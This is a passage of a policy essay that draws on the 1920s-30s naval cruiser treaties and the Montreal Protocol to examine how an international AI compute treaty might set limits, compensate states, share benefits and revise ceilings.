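For cruisers, which scout for the fleet and protect trade, the treaty capped each ship at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no total. The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to agree on one. The United States wanted large, long-range cruisers with 8-inch guns because it had few bases abroad. Britain, which had bases around the world and long shipping routes to patrol, wanted many small cruisers with 6-inch guns. The Americans proposed at most 300,000 tons each. The British wanted 70 to 75 cruisers, which came to about 600,000 tons. The Americans raised their offer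 to 400,000 tons, but the talks still failed.

### The yardstick

In April 1929, the American ambassador Hugh Gibson proposed comparing cruisers with a formula, which became known as the "yardstick". Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, gives Admiral Hilary Jones's version:

E = D × A × G

*E* is a ship's fighting value, *D* its displacement, *A* a factor for age and *G* a factor for guns. *A* is 1.00 for a new ship and falls by 0.02 a year. Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because the smaller gun fires faster. The ships in this example are invented:

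| Cruiser | D (tons) | A | G | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, 8-inch guns | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| 5 years old, 6-inch guns | 7,500 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 6,480 |
| 15 years old, 6-inch guns | 4,500 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 3,024 |

One new large cruiser would count for slightly more than three of the oldest ships.

Anyone can check a ship's age and guns, but how much weight a formula should give each is a matter of opinion. The General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the US Navy, thought a cruiser lost half its value in 20 years, while Jones put the loss at 40%. The Board would have preferred no formula.

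Oddly, each side also gained by praising the other's ships, because if the formula rated small cruisers as weak, Britain could keep more of them for the same score. In December 1929, the British naval writer Hector Bywater used the yardstick to argue that Britain's navy was weaker than America's in everything except small cruisers, according to the news report *POWERS NAVY STRENGTH*.

Britain and the United States never agreed on the weights in the formula. TIME reported that neither Britain nor Japan had asked to see the formula by the time the Geneva disarmament commission adjourned in 1929. Later that year, Braisted notes, the Americans kept the values they were using secret from the British.

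On September 11, President Hoover had the General Board apply the yardstick to a proposed British fleet of 50 cruisers. The equivalent American fleet was 21 large cruisers, ten existing small ones and five new small ones. Adding the gun factor reduced the five new small cruisers to 4.5. Hoover took the result as the Navy's definition of parity, but Price reports that the officers said later that day they had only done the arithmetic. The formula had not settled the main dispute, which was whether the United States would have 21 large cruisers or the 18 that Britain would accept.

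### Separate totals for separate ships

The London treaty of 1930 gave each class of ship its own total, in tons, which the three navies had to meet by the end of 1936:

| Class | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
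| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The United States could have 18 large cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. In return, Britain got more cruiser tonnage overall, 339,000 tons against 323,500 for the United States. Japan got 60% of the American tonnage in large cruisers, 70% in small ones and equality in submarines.

One piece of the yardstick survived in the treaty, which let the United States exchange any of its last three large cruisers for 15,166 tons of small ones. Since a large cruiser was about 10,000 tons, a ton of small cruiser counted as 0.66 tons of large cruiser. At that weight, ignoring age, the American and British cruiser allowances are within half a percent of each other. At Jones's weight of 0.96, Britain's is about 4% larger. The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929) had called this kind of parity "a fiction", though a harmless one if states kept the peace.

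The weights in a composite measure therefore determine which states count as equal, however accurately inspectors measure everything else. The separate totals were also a political bargain, but each navy could see what it was getting and outsiders could count the ships. By February 1930, even the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, was talking about the yardstick's "futility". But it had helped by giving the two governments a reason to resume negotiations.

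### Several AI limits at once

Governments would probably argue about the weights in an AI formula too. If a treaty based each state's chip allowance partly on population and partly on economic output, each tenth of the weight moved from output to population would cut the United States' allowance by about 960,000 H100-equivalents, out of a world total of 44 million, and raise India's by about 630,000. China, whose allowance would be about the same either way, could trade its support for something it cared about more.

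Separate limits avoid that argument. Combining a ceiling on training runs with a per-head allowance for everyday use would ease the burden on populous states with little hardware, but inspectors would have to tell the two uses apart. That is harder than telling cruisers apart. Japan built four cruisers with 6.1-inch guns in the 1930s and refitted them with 8-inch guns after the treaty limits lapsed. The refitting took months in a shipyard. A data center could switch from serving users to training a model much faster, so inspectors would need to monitor it continuously.

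A treaty could also use a compute threshold to decide which models inspectors test. Inspectors could then allow a harmless model, such as one that reads tumor scans, even if its training exceeded the threshold. Most developers would never need a test, because few train models that large. But a developer that could gain an exemption by scoring low would have a reason to hide what its model can do, so the exemptions would be only as reliable as the tests.

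A state that benefits from the gaps in one measure has reason to block another. American developers with efficient methods do well under a compute ceiling, for example, so the US government might resist adding a capability limit. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto such a change.

### Later deadlines for some states

Giving some states more time to comply costs no money, and an inspector can check a deadline as easily as a number. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low consumption per head ten extra years. In an AI treaty, a delay would mainly ease compliance costs, because a small importer would have time to set up a registry and train its staff.

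Delaying the limit itself is riskier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. If an exempt state's hardware grew 2.6-fold and algorithms improved threefold each year, then after two years a training run of the same length could achieve what would have taken 61 times as much hardware at the start.

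Exempt states could also attract business from non-exempt states. An American company might move its chips to a country with a later deadline or rent computing power there. Counting chips by owner would prevent some of this, but inspectors would then have to trace owners through subsidiaries and leases.

A safer option would be to delay only the registration of small clusters and apply the ceiling on training everywhere from the first day. The clusters would have to be very small, though. On the draft's assumptions, 100 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months, so a two-year delay for clusters of that size would let a secret project finish before anyone had to declare the hardware.

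The states that have to comply first could block such a delay. Those just above the cutoff would have the most reason to try, because they would face the full rules while slightly smaller states did not.

### Paying states to comply

The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of giving up ozone-destroying chemicals, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. The initial budget was $160 million for 1991–93, rising to $240 million if China and India joined, which they did. The parties agreed on $965 million for 2024–26. The three-year budgets since 1991 add up to more than $5 billion.

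Developed countries pay into the fund according to the United Nations' scale of dues. Developing countries have seven of the 14 seats on its executive committee. A decision that goes to a vote needs a majority of each group, so donors can't set the terms alone.

A fund that covered only the compliance costs of an AI treaty would be affordable. In the earlier registry example, a small importer's hypothetical bill was $4 million a year. If 150 states each needed that much, the total would be $600 million a year. That is nearly twice the ozone fund's current yearly budget, but less than a thousandth of the roughly $1 trillion that companies spend each year on AI chips and data centers. Payments wouldn't make the limit harder to check, and could make it easier by funding registries that poor states would otherwise neglect.

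Lost abilities are much harder to compensate for. The ozone fund could calculate its payments because safer chemicals and new equipment had prices. A state that gives up training its own frontier model can't buy an equivalent, and nobody knows what the model would have been worth.

Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would at first pay the whole regular budget. But such budgets normally cover an organization's own staff and inspectors, so Kenya would probably still have to fund its national registry. Relying on two payers is also risky, because if they split the bill evenly, either could halve the inspectors' budget by refusing to pay.

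### Sharing AI instead of money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three ways to share the benefits of AI. The last two columns of the table are judgments about how each would work under a limit.

| What states share | Examples | Can the giver stop? | Effect on the limit |
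|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Chips, data, skilled people, training methods | Can stop deliveries, but can't take back knowledge | Better methods let developers do more under a compute ceiling |
| Access to finished systems | Applications, online services, open models | Yes for online services, no for models already released | Small for online services, larger for open models |
| Financial proceeds | Company profits, tax revenue | Can stop future payments | None directly |

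Sharing training methods would probably do the most to help a latecomer catch up, but it is also the riskiest option. Money is the safest thing to share, but it gives a country no control over the AI it depends on.

Dennis and colleagues recognize that sharing could spread dangerous capabilities or make AI development less safe by intensifying competition. They suggest starting with low-risk projects, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development goals. These projects would ease the burden on poor states without affecting the limit, but would do little for a mid-sized economy that wanted its own frontier model.

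Another low-risk option would be to share the existing models that the draft treaty lets American companies keep. Other states would benefit from using them on equal terms, and no one would have to train a new model. The models could stay in monitored data centers, so inspectors would have nothing new to count. Users could still misuse them, so the same safeguards would have to apply in every country. Either the companies that own the models or the American government could refuse.

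Dennis and colleagues also consider whether benefit sharing is needed at all, since AI products may spread through the market, as many already have. But a tight limit on chips would make computing power scarce, and companies might then serve their richest customers first.

The benefits might also arrive late or not at all. In 2009, developed countries promised to mobilize $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. By the OECD's count, they first reached that amount in 2022. Access to AI can end much faster than a climate grant can. In mid-2026, the American government suspended access to Anthropic's most advanced models over security concerns, according to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026). Dennis and colleagues also raise the risk that a powerful state could threaten to withdraw access to get its way on an unrelated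 issue.

The Montreal Protocol partly protects recipients by acknowledging that developing countries' ability to comply depends on the promised money and technology. Copying this would be dangerous if a missed payment released a state from a limit on hazardous training. Donors could instead pay several years in advance, which would protect recipients without loosening the limit. For recipients promised access to models, contracts with more than one supplier might offer similar protection.

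### What China offers developing countries

States with no say in American or Chinese AI policy are already receiving offers of cooperation. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, as Cao and Sun (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. China was still working to get it running.

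The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's aims include widening access to AI and promoting safe systems. Six of its member states also belong to the RCC, a regional communications body. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the new organization's main functions as aligning technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI, and does not include limiting frontier models among them.

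President Xi announced further offers the day after the signing, in a speech published as *Full text* (Xi, 2026). Over five years, China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places in training programs and seminars, set up AI application centers with six regional groups, and help 30 countries use its weather-warning system. If 130 countries shared the training places equally, each would get about eight a year. Xi did not mention chips, and he gave no budget for these offers.

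According to bne IntelliNews, Brazil's government said joining the organization would help narrow gaps in access to AI and let members coordinate strategy and do joint research. Some leaders are wary of any limits. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, quotes Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, as saying, "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning".

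The United States is competing for partners too. It signed its own AI Opportunity Statement with 35 countries in June 2026, and Kazakhstan is reportedly the only country in both groups. That same month, the G7 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026).

These are mostly announcements, so they show what governments think will attract partners, not what the partners will get. Open models may be the most valuable part of the Chinese offer, because a user can keep a downloaded model even if relations worsen. But in DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes speculation that Chinese companies will not be able to keep releasing open models as training becomes more expensive.

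The offers still affect what a treaty would have to provide. Brazil can get training places and a role in setting standards without admitting inspectors, so an agreement that requires inspections has to offer more. Brazil's leverage also depends on the rivalry between the two powers. Once they had agreed on a limit, they would have less reason to compete for Brazil's support, so a state in its position should negotiate its benefits before it signs.

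### Revising the numbers on a schedule

The parties would have to keep lowering a compute ceiling to offset better algorithms. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 1.1 × 10^23 after two years if algorithms improved threefold a year, or 2.8 × 10^22 if they improved sixfold. Governments that wanted to keep training would argue for the slower rate.

The limit would remain a single number between revisions, so scheduled changes would hardly complicate checking. The treaty would need a rule for training runs already under way on the day the ceiling changed. Inspectors could also measure the rate of progress by training the same reference model every year with the best methods they knew, and lower the ceiling to match. Their measurements would miss methods that companies kept secret.

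Lowering the ceiling protects the owners of finished models, because latecomers can't use better algorithms to catch up. Raising it as safety methods improve would help latecomers, as would a deadline for companies to retire their old models. A fair schedule would probably need both a falling ceiling and a retirement date, or shared access to the old models.

Under the draft treaty, the United States or China could also block a revision, which no single state can do under the Montreal Protocol. The protocol's parties review the evidence at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for chemicals the protocol already covers. That majority must include most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. The new schedule binds every party without further ratification. The United States and China would be reluctant to accept this for AI, because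 other states could outvote them on a matter of national security.

A scheduled revision also gives a dissatisfied state a convenient time to leave. Japan wanted the same naval limits as the United States and Britain. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of the next naval conference. The tonnage limits in the Washington and London treaties lapsed at the end of that year.
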